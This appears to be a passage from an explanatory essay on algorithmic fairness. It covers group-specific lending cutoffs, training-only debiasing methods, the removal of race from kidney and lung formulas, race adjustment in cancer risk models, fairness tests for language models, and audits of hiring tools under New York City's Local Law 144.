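2. Use past records of scores, repayment and group membership to calculate, for every possible cutoff in each group, what share of the people who repay and what share of those who default would get a loan.
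3. Look for cutoffs that make both shares the same in every group. If there are none, use two cutoffs for a group, accept everyone above the higher one, and accept people between them at random with a fixed probability.
4. Of all the combinations that work, choose the one that costs the lender least.

The lender then needs only a new applicant's score and group to make a decision. Hardt and his co-authors also propose a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment only among people who would repay. The lender can usually meet it with one fixed cutoff per group and no randomness.

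The bank from the first loan example has only two scores, so it needs randomness to meet either standard. Suppose that a default costs it six times what a repaid loan earns. Its most profitable options, apart from refusing everyone, are:

| | One cutoff for everyone | Equal opportunity | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 90% score: share approved | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| Group B, 90% score: share approved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
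| Group B, 10% score: share approved | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Approved among those who would repay (A, B) | 90%, 69% | 69%, 69% | 71%, 71% |
| Approved among those who would default (A, B) | 10%, 3% | 8%, 3% | 8%, 8% |
| Profit, in repaid loans | 21.0 | 17.5 | −4.7 |

The bank achieves equal opportunity by turning away almost a quarter of group A's strong applicants, and nobody in group B gains. Equal error rates would turn the bank's profit into a loss, so it would do better to refuse everyone, which also equalizes the error rates.

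The costs were smaller in a study of real scores. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, divided by race into four groups, and assumed that a lender profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared each policy with the most profitable cutoff for each race:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
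| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Knowing race could therefore add less than 1% to the lender's profit. Its main value was that it made other policies possible. The percentages would not carry over directly to real lending, because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan. At a credit score of 620, a common cutoff, the default rate was 18% for any account and about 2% for a new loan.

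Hardt and colleagues argue that their standards give lenders the right incentive. A lender with a single cutoff loses little by predicting badly for a small group, but one that must equalize error rates has to treat every group as inaccurately as the one it predicts worst. It can recover the lost profit by collecting better data on that group. Until it does, some applicants are also worse off. In the credit study, equal error rates made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get loans.

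### A model for each group

Separate cutoffs don't help when the same fact has opposite meanings in different groups. In the example of the engineers and the economists, an engineering degree is a good sign in the minority and a bad sign in the majority. Many common models are linear, meaning they give each fact a fixed number of points and add them up. Such a model can give points for engineering and points for belonging to the minority, but it must give the degree the same number of points in both groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* proves that in some populations, any single linear classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than separate classifiers for each group, even if it uses group membership.

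The paper proposes training a separate classifier for each group:

1. Divide the training data by group.
2. For each group, find the most accurate classifier for every possible number of acceptances.
3. Try every combination of one classifier per group, and choose the one with the lowest joint loss, a formula that weighs errors against differences between the groups.

If the formula for the joint loss gives the gap between two groups' error rates more weight than the errors themselves, minimizing the loss may mean deliberately serving the better-off group worse. The paper compares this to a teacher who misteaches the stronger students so that their results fall to the level of the others. To rule this out, the paper requires that additional errors never lower the joint loss when the number of acceptances in each group stays the same.

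Small groups are the main difficulty. The paper's remedy is to train each group's classifier on other groups' records too, but with less weight. The weight ranges from 0, which ignores the other groups, to 1, which counts all records equally, and the developer chooses the value that predicts best on records set aside for testing. In tests on more than 40 public datasets, this method reduced errors on many and increased them on far fewer. Separate classifiers trained only on their own group's records did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single classifier that included group membership. Each test defined its groups by the first suitable yes-or-no column in the dataset, so the results show how the method works but not how much women or racial minorities would gain from it.

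Using membership can also hurt some of the people who disclose it. Suppose that a lender has equal numbers of four kinds of customers and estimates their risk of default with a linear model:

| | True risk | Estimate without age and sex | Estimate with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 10% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Older men | 30% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Younger women | 30% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Older women | 20% | 22.5% | 27.5% |

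Adding age and sex to the model reduces the average squared error by 18% but triples the error for older women, who might then pay more for a loan because they gave their age and sex. The model adds one amount to its estimate for being a woman and another for being older, but older women are safer borrowers than younger women or older men. A separate estimate for each of the four subgroups would solve this, given enough data, but every further trait makes the subgroups smaller. A lender can compare the errors with and without age and sex in each subgroup, and ignore these traits where they make the estimates worse. The paper on decoupled classifiers acknowledges that it is unclear how far to subdivide people and that the groups may be hard to define.

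### Methods that use membership only in training

Some developers try to equalize outcomes by using group membership in training but not in the decision. They might change some past rejections in the disadvantaged group to acceptances, or penalize the algorithm during training when its predictions correlate with membership. These methods depend on proxies for membership in the remaining data. If that data were statistically independent of membership, any rule based on it alone would already accept both groups at the same rate.

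The coaching example shows what a proxy can do to individuals. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and equally able, and that the college knows applicants' addresses but not their groups. A prosperous neighborhood is home to 80% of the coached group and 20% of the other. These four applicants all have an ability of 600:

| Applicant | Test score | Corrected by group | Corrected by neighborhood | Corrected until the groups' averages match |
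|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached, prosperous neighborhood | 650 | 600 | 610 | 567 |
| Coached, elsewhere | 650 | 600 | 640 | 650 |
| Uncoached, prosperous neighborhood | 600 | 600 | 560 | 517 |
| Uncoached, elsewhere | 600 | 600 | 590 | 600 |

Coaching raised the average score by 40 points in the prosperous neighborhood and by 10 points elsewhere. Subtracting these amounts from the scores in each area still leaves coached applicants 32 points ahead on average. To close the gap, the college has to subtract 83 points from everyone in the prosperous neighborhood. Coached and uncoached applicants then have equal average scores, but a coached applicant from elsewhere is 133 points ahead of an equally able, uncoached applicant from the prosperous neighborhood, up from 50 before any correction.

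Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found the same kind of reshuffling in experiments. They first simulated 2,000 job candidates. The men averaged 11 years of work experience and the women 5, and the women tended to have longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience. A training-only method brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted several less experienced men with long hair.

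They then used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. A model trained on the altered data admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. The training-only method also turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other data resembled men's. Few women were affected this way, but the other data only weakly predicted gender in this case.

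Lipton and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same accuracy on five public datasets. Separate cutoffs made the groups' acceptance rates almost equal on four datasets, and the training-only method did so on one. The comparison included only one training-only method, which finds approximate solutions, so another might do better. But Lipton and colleagues also prove that no training-only method can beat the best separate cutoffs. For any given acceptance rate in each group, the most accurate choice is to accept the people in that group with the highest predicted chances, as separate cutoffs do. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for small groups.

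### What the best blind rule does

The reshuffling would remain even with better algorithms. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) studies the most accurate predictions of a number, such as a salary, that have the same distribution in two groups. If the rule can use group membership, the solution is to find each person's rank within their own group, then average the two groups' predicted salaries at that rank, weighted by group size. Everyone keeps their rank within their group. For example, if the groups are equally large and their median predictions are $40,000 and $60,000, the person in the middle of either group is predicted to earn $50,000.

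Without group membership, there is no explicit formula of this kind. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best rule then uses both the ordinary prediction and an estimate of how likely the person is to belong to each group. In general, this rule doesn't preserve the order within groups. For yes-or-no decisions, the best blind rule sometimes rejects a candidate when it accepts many people, yet accepts the same candidate when it accepts fewer.

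In the equations of *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), a rule that uses group membership is a special case of a blind rule, with the estimated probability of membership replaced by 0 or 1. Both rules do the same calculation, but the blind one uses less accurate information about membership.

A developer could instead try to remove all traces of membership from the data before training. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ between groups, cleaned data that look the same in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, contain no information about the outcome. Partial cleaning can preserve some predictive power, but the larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness the developer has to give up for it.

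Training-only methods can also create bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that, in the admissions example, such a method favors applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This puts women who want to study machine learning at a disadvantage and may reinforce the divide the policy was meant to reduce. Lipton and colleagues add that developers have a reason to collect data that predict membership but not performance, because those data help the method equalize outcomes.

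### The objection to judging people by group

Many people believe that it is wrong to judge someone by race or sex even when doing so improves accuracy. US legal theory calls this the anticlassification principle. A talk summary by the researcher Sharad Goel, in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, lists it as one of three prominent formal definitions of fairness in machine learning and applies it to proxies as well as to the traits themselves. Its defenders can argue that people don't choose these traits and deserve to be judged on their own records. They can add that governments and employers have long used such classifications to do harm, and that a system built to help a group could later be turned against it. The paper on decoupled classifiers acknowledges that its method could be used to discriminate.

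The coaching example can be changed to support them. Suppose that only 80% of the coached group receives coaching. The average bonus is then 40 points, and a college that corrects by group marks an uncoached member with an ability of 600 down to 560 because of advantages that other people had. The neighborhood correction did the same to the uncoached applicant from the prosperous area. As in Binns's example of the exam taken in a second language, the college would do better to adjust for the cause itself, in this case coaching, although applicants would have a reason to hide it.

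One reply is that a blind rule also judges people by what others are like, as when an employer judges the minority's engineers by engineers in general. Any prediction generalizes from some set of people, so the employer can only choose which set. This answers the demand that people be judged purely as individuals, but not the worry about history, since a generalization about race can stigmatize people in a way that one about engineers does not. People may therefore reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid generalizing about race. How much they should accept depends on the decision, since the stakes of including race in a doctor's formula differ from those of including it in a lender's.

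Another reply is that blind policies often pursue the same goals covertly. *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003) studies colleges that give up explicit racial preferences but still want a racially diverse class. Such a college can reward other traits that are more common in the group it wants to favor. Training-only methods automate the same strategy. Constitutional law may distinguish these methods from group-specific cutoffs, but anyone who objects to the cutoffs on principle has much the same reason to object to the methods. Such a person could consistently support collecting better information about each applicant, or accept unequal outcomes.

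It can also be hard to tell whether a correction introduces judgment by group or removes it. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce the same statistics on scores, outcomes and group membership. In one, the most accurate credit score relies partly on a fact that reveals people's group, such as the language they speak at home, and equalizing the error rates removes that fact's influence. In the other, repayment and the score both depend only on wealth, which differs between the groups, so equalizing the error rates means adjusting the score by group. Someone who opposes classifying people by group would welcome the first correction and reject the second, but could not tell them apart without knowing what causes people to repay.

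## Removing race from medical formulas, and group differences in language models

Doctors also have to ask what a group label is a proxy for. Many formulas for interpreting a test or estimating a risk have included the patient's race, often with only a guess at why it mattered. In recent years a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped it, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Their experience shows that the effects of blindness to race depend heavily on the formula.

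### Race in the kidney formula

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this rate directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it. Doctors usually estimate the rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

In 1999 the developers of MDRD, a widely used formula for estimating kidney function, added a multiplier for Black patients because Black participants in their study had more creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function. Only 187 of the 1,628 participants were Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff assigned race themselves, probably by looking at skin color. The usual explanation for the difference was that Black Americans have more muscle, which *Clinical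 Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes as conjecture. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the multiplier raised Black patients' estimates by 21% in the common version of MDRD and by 16% in its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI.

Two US kidney organizations formed a task force in 2020, and it recommended that every US laboratory switch at once to a version of CKD-EPI refitted without race. For creatinine c, in milligrams per deciliter, the 2021 formula is

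estimate = 142 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The table compares it with the 2009 formula for two 50-year-old men.

| Creatinine | 2009 formula, if Black | 2009 formula, if not Black | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| 1.4 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 61.2 |

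US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. At a creatinine level of 3.6, a white man could start under the 2009 formula but a Black man could not, while both can under the 2021 formula. An estimate below 60 is a usual sign of chronic kidney disease, so a white man with a level of 1.4 (second row) may no longer get the diagnosis under the 2021 formula. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis.

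Williams also disputes that the old formula was biased. He argues that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. The new formula slightly underestimates function in Black people and slightly overestimates it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of another blood test for kidney function. Such errors are expected when a single formula is fitted to groups whose creatinine levels differ on average. As a result, Black patients are recommended treatment slightly early relative to their measured function, and others slightly late. Supporters of the new formula can reply that delay is the more dangerous error for Black Americans, who are over three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure.

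Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy the formula loses when race is removed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Inker and colleagues found the refitted formula assigned patients to the right stage of disease about as often as before, with modest bias. It also reports that Hsu and colleagues found larger errors when race was left out, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. Both teams suggested using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, because estimates based on it are about equally accurate whatever the patient's race. This is a better solution than either creatinine formula because it removes the reason for including race instead of ignoring it.

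*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that US health systems have still adopted the 2021 formula unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and leading pharmacy organizations urged doctors to also use race-free estimates when prescribing drugs. That proposal would mainly replace an older formula that never included race, so it has more to do with accuracy and consistency than with blindness to race.

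### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned formulas that include race. Because the ban did not help Black patients whom the old formulas had already delayed, the network ordered hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times, starting in January 2023. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe the rule in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. A hospital must find an old test result for which the formula with race gave an estimate above 20 but a formula without race would have given 20 or less. It then moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. The Black man in the first row of the table would qualify.

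The remedy for candidates affected by the old formula uses race, even though the new formula doesn't. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* offers hospitals a list of their current candidates who are recorded as Black in OPTN's data. Without records of race, hospitals could have recalculated everyone's estimates, but they could not have told whose estimates the old formula had inflated.

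By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace, so the decline does not suggest that Black candidates were losing their gain.

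Because kidneys are scarce, moving some people up the waiting list moves others down. Black candidates made up 31% of those in the study. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else. Instead, transplants for everyone else rose by an estimated 0.6 per 1,000 listings, at a time when the overall transplant rate was increasing. The extra supply may have spared other patients a visible loss, but some probably still waited longer than they would have without the policy. Lyden and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates.

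Missing medical records limited the remedy. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some of the rest may never have been tested before their kidneys failed. Others may have been listed at hospitals with too few staff to search years of records from elsewhere. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of 274 eligible patients lacked the necessary laboratory documents.

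The correction also reaches only people who get onto the list. The chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund said in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy had made up for a historical wrong, but that getting listed remained the main obstacle. A Black veteran is suing the organization that managed the waiting list over the delay he attributes to inflated scores. Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* that a federal judge in Georgia allowed his discrimination claim to proceed.

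### Equal accuracy, different winners

Doctors test the lungs by measuring how much air a person can blow out and comparing it with the normal amount for someone of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the comparison usually included race too. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* reports that, for Black people in a US health survey, the normal volume for the first second of breath averaged 3.5 liters under the equation for white people and 3.0 liters under the equation for Black people. Someone who blows out 2.7 liters in that second reaches 77% of the first figure and 90% of the second. The equation for white people classified 37% of the Black participants as having low volume, compared with 9% under the equation for Black people.

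The lower standard treats smaller lung volumes in Black people as normal. If pollution, poor housing or dangerous work caused part of the difference, the standard hides the damage. Restricting the reference group to healthy people doesn't fully solve this, because people with no diagnosis can still have damaged lungs. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* adds that low lung function is linked to mortality to a similar degree whatever a patient's race. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation, which is in effect a weighted average of the equations for different groups.

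Researchers applied the old and new equations to data on about 369,000 people, mostly from the United States and Britain. The two were almost equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital admissions and death. On a measure closely related to the AUC, they differed by about 0.01 at most. Yet the projected consequences for the United States were large:

| Projected net change under the race-neutral equation | Black people | White people |
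|---|---|---|
| Findings of reduced lung volume without obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Adults failing the lung standard for firefighters | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Annual disability pay for veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The money and job figures are projections. The job figures include people who would never apply to be firefighters, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

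Finding lung impairment in more members of a group can bring them treatment and disability pay, but it can also lose someone a job. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, studied 1,533 children. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, the race-neutral equation found reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did, making further testing more likely. However, surgeons who see race-neutral results are less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient, which may prevent dangerous complications in some patients and deny others a cure.

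The accuracy figures don't show these effects because they average over every possible cutoff. At the usual cutoff, the neutral equation finds more true cases among Black people but also raises more false alarms, while among white people it finds fewer true cases and raises fewer false alarms. Neither equation is clearly better for every purpose, so an institution that changes its equation should also reconsider its cutoffs. The American Medical Association's guides to permanent impairment, which most US states use for workers' compensation, are due to drop race in their next update. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that the researchers behind that change also want a remedy for workers who were underpaid because of the old equations. As with kidney patients, finding those workers would require records of race.

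### When race corrects for poor records

Race can improve a prediction for reasons other than biology, as it does when medical records are less complete for one group. A family history of colorectal cancer normally raises a person's estimated risk, but a blank in the record is weaker evidence of low risk if the doctor never asked or the patient didn't know. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 US primary care patients and found that the availability and detail of family history differed by race, ethnicity and language.

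Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how this affects predictions. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest white. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer, but they were less likely to report a relative with the disease and more likely to say they didn't know their family history.

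The researchers built two models of ten-year risk from the same information, such as age, smoking and past screening. One left out race, while the other included it and could weight family history differently for Black and white participants.

| Estimated effect on the odds of colorectal cancer | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Family history, white participants | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
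| Family history, Black participants | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
| Being Black, with no reported family history | not included | × 1.38 |

The blind model used a compromise weight that was wrong for both groups. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. Of the half of participants rated highest-risk, 66% were Black under the blind model and 74% under the model with race. Removing race would therefore have moved some Black patients out of the group most likely to get screening, the opposite of its effect in the kidney formula.

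Poor record-keeping is probably not the whole explanation, since unequal access to care and environmental differences could also raise Black participants' risk. The value of family history still differed when the researchers treated "don't know" as a separate answer, so recording the uncertainty better would not have been enough to remove the difference in these data. The researchers still regard race as a way of coping with poor data, and argue that equity requires collecting better data.

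### How much a better estimate is worth

Including race improved overall accuracy only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.606 to 0.613. Even a correction that changes many estimates may not help patients much, because it changes decisions only for people near the cutoff, for whom the decision often matters least.

Suppose screening is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1.5% risk of cancer, so that the cost and harm of screening 1,000 people equal the benefit of finding 15 cancers. If a model that ignores race fails to recommend screening for 1,000 people whose true risk is 1.6%, screening them would have found 16 cancers, so the net loss equals the benefit of finding one. If their true risk is 3%, the net loss is 15 times as large. Including race is therefore most valuable when it corrects large errors. The average benefit can also be small even when the benefit is larger for the group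 whose risk the model underestimates.

This reasoning assumes that the cutoff marks the point where benefit and harm balance, but the cutoffs for transplant waiting time and disability pay don't mark such a point. A patient whose kidney estimate falls from 20.5 to 19.5 is hardly sicker, but can begin to gain priority for a transplant. When a formula controls access to something valuable, small adjustments for race can matter a great deal even if they barely affect accuracy. A doctor who objects to using race may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate estimate for a screening decision, but an institution that grants an entitlement also has to justify which group gains.

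### Why doctors object to using race

Race is a poor substitute for the causes that a formula is meant to capture. If muscle mass affects creatinine, a multiplier for race overcorrects for a Black patient with little muscle and makes no correction for a white patient with a lot. The categories are also crude, since the 2009 kidney formula requires a patient with one Black parent and one white parent to be classified as Black or not Black, and the choice changes the estimate by 16%. Definitions of race also vary between countries, so a multiplier estimated from a few hundred Americans may be of little use elsewhere.

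A related concern is that including race in a formula can make a social category look like a biological fact, and doctors may then stop looking for causes they could treat. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes both this concern and the opposing one, that leaving race out can make predictions worse, especially for minority patients.

The objections are strongest where a formula uses race to redefine what is normal, as the lung equations did. They are weaker where a model uses race to account for records that are less reliable for some patients. This does not require assuming that Black bodies differ, and leaving race out would mean treating unequal records as equally informative. A developer should still first try to measure the cause itself, as cystatin C largely allows kidney doctors to do.

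### Testing chatbots by changing the name

Developers of language models usually test for unfairness by changing a person's group and checking whether the answer changes. DiscrimEval, for example, is a set of questions about decisions such as hiring and lending. Versions of each question differ only in the person's age, gender and race, and any difference in the model's probability of answering yes counts as discrimination.

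A tester can state the group or give only a name that suggests it. Names are more realistic, because people often tell a chatbot their name but seldom their race. The 2026 résumé experiment by Leininger and colleagues used names and found differences in wording between male and female names.

Identical treatment is usually the right standard for these tests, since a person's name is weak evidence of what they need. But a model would also get a perfect score if it ignored groups altogether, even when a question was about a real difference between them.

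### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this second kind of failure in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Their examples include Google's Gemini producing images of racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal.

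Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four parts cover facts about religious populations, the makeup of occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The other four cover value judgments, such as which stereotype is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each part, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. In one legal question, a shop bans headwear. It may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

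The researchers calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness = A / 1,000, where A is the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction.
- Contextual awareness = A / (A + W), where W is the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the other 1,000 questions.

A model that answers 600 of the first set correctly and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second scores 0.60 and 0.75. A model that always chose the right group in the first set, but also singled out a group in every question of the second, would score 1 and 0.5. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both scores.

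Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on two popular fairness tests, with scores of at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new test. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

Ordinary debiasing made difference awareness worse. The researchers tested four published instructions, such as telling a model to give an unbiased answer and avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. Scores fell in almost every case, most of all on the value questions. Some models also abandoned correct answers, for example by first saying that women were overrepresented in an occupation and then, after the instruction, saying that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, perhaps because the instruction made models less likely to deny that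 either group had a claim. Instructions to pay more attention to differences improved difference awareness but also led models to make distinctions where they shouldn't.

The results on facts are stronger evidence of a fault than the results on values, because a low score on the value questions can simply mean that a model's answers differ from the researchers' views. For example, one part assumes that underrepresented groups deserve greater recruitment efforts, which many people dispute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the parts that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. The legal part also uses only 66 scenarios, reworded many times, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a chatbot behaves in conversation. Much more capable models have replaced all ten since 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. Still, the study found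 no link between capability and difference awareness, which is a reason to test newer models instead of assuming that they have improved.

### What better information can replace

In both medicine and language models, ignoring group membership removed some unjustified distinctions and also some useful ones. A check for equal treatment alone would not detect the loss of useful distinctions. The race-blind cancer model would pass because it gives the same risk to Black and white patients with the same records, and so would a chatbot that denies a real difference between men and women.

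In medicine, researchers can often compare an estimate with a direct measurement or a later illness. They can also look for whatever race is a proxy for and measure that instead. A language model's answer to a factual question can be checked too, but no later outcome will show which of two insults is more harmful. Better measurement also can't always replace information about group membership. For example, a military draft that applies only to men depends on sex itself.

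The cancer model needs each patient's race as an input, but a chatbot can explain who is subject to the draft, or when an employer must accommodate a hijab, without any information about the person asking. Difference awareness therefore depends mostly on knowledge about groups, so a chatbot's developer has little reason to record which groups its users belong to.

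## Testing for discrimination with and without membership records

A developer can test a chatbot for unfair treatment by mentioning the groups in the test questions, but an auditor of a lender or an employer usually has to know which groups real applicants belong to. The auditor needs this information for only a sample of applicants, and the system that makes the decisions never needs it.

### Checking a system from outside

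Dwork and colleagues credit the computer scientist Boaz Barak with observing that their method can certify a classifier with data the classifier does not use. For example, a regulator with the similarity metric could check the decisions of a bank that had never seen it.

Finding unfairness this way is much easier than ruling it out. A single pair of applicants treated too differently proves a violation. But if an auditor checks 3,000 random pairs from a pool of 1,000 applicants and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of the 499,500 possible pairs violate the condition, which could still mean almost 500 pairs. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's chances. If the bank reveals only its decisions, the auditor would have to submit the same application about 400 times to estimate one applicant's chances to within 5 percentage points.

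Tests that compare groups need less information about each person, but they always need the group:

| Test | What the auditor needs for each person in the sample |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Group and decision |
| Equal error rates | Group, decision and actual outcome |
| Calibration | Group, score and actual outcome |
| The 2012 condition | Chance of each decision and distances to other people (group only if the metric uses it) |

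Outcomes can be harder to get than labels, because refused applicants have none.

An organization can collect membership labels without letting them influence its decisions. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that most of the recruitment tools it looked at asked an optional demographic question at the end of the process, and that employers did not use the answers to choose candidates.

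### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a bank approves 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants. An auditor has labels for 1,000 people in the majority and fewer in the minority, and applies a conventional significance test at the 5% level.

| Labeled minority applicants | Margin of error for the gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | about 17% |
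| 100 | ±10 points | about 49% |
| 400 | ±6 points | about 93% |

With 25 labeled members, the auditor will probably report no significant difference, which a reader could mistake for evidence of fairness. Labeling more of the majority barely helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample has to include 8,000 people to contain 400 minority members. Comparing how often the bank wrongly refuses people requires an even larger sample, because the comparison includes only applicants who would have repaid.

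Regulators may also tolerate small gaps, which makes cases near the limit very hard to decide. If the limit is 5 points and the true gap is 15, an auditor needs about 300 people from each group for an 80% chance of showing that the bank is over the limit. If the true gap is 6 points, the auditor needs about 31,000 from each group. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied auditors who query a system one case at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. Audits of systems near the limit often ended without an answer. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions could shorten tests of statistical parity considerably, but it helped little near the limit. The gap in average scores can also differ from the gap in decisions.

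### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires audits of this kind under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The four-fifths rule corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not require them to act on a low ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

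For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap in who gets selected, which is what matters to applicants. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them come from one group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

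The auditor needs to know applicants' race and sex, but the New York Civil Liberties Union notes that employers may have this data only if candidates choose to report it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) also found that the share of applicants with missing data ranged from under 3% to over 50%.

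Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing labels could matter. If an audit knows of n applicants from a group, of whom s were successful, and x applicants have no label, then

s / (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Both limits assume that all x applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 100 applicants have no recorded race, the true ratio could be from 0.6 to about 1.27.

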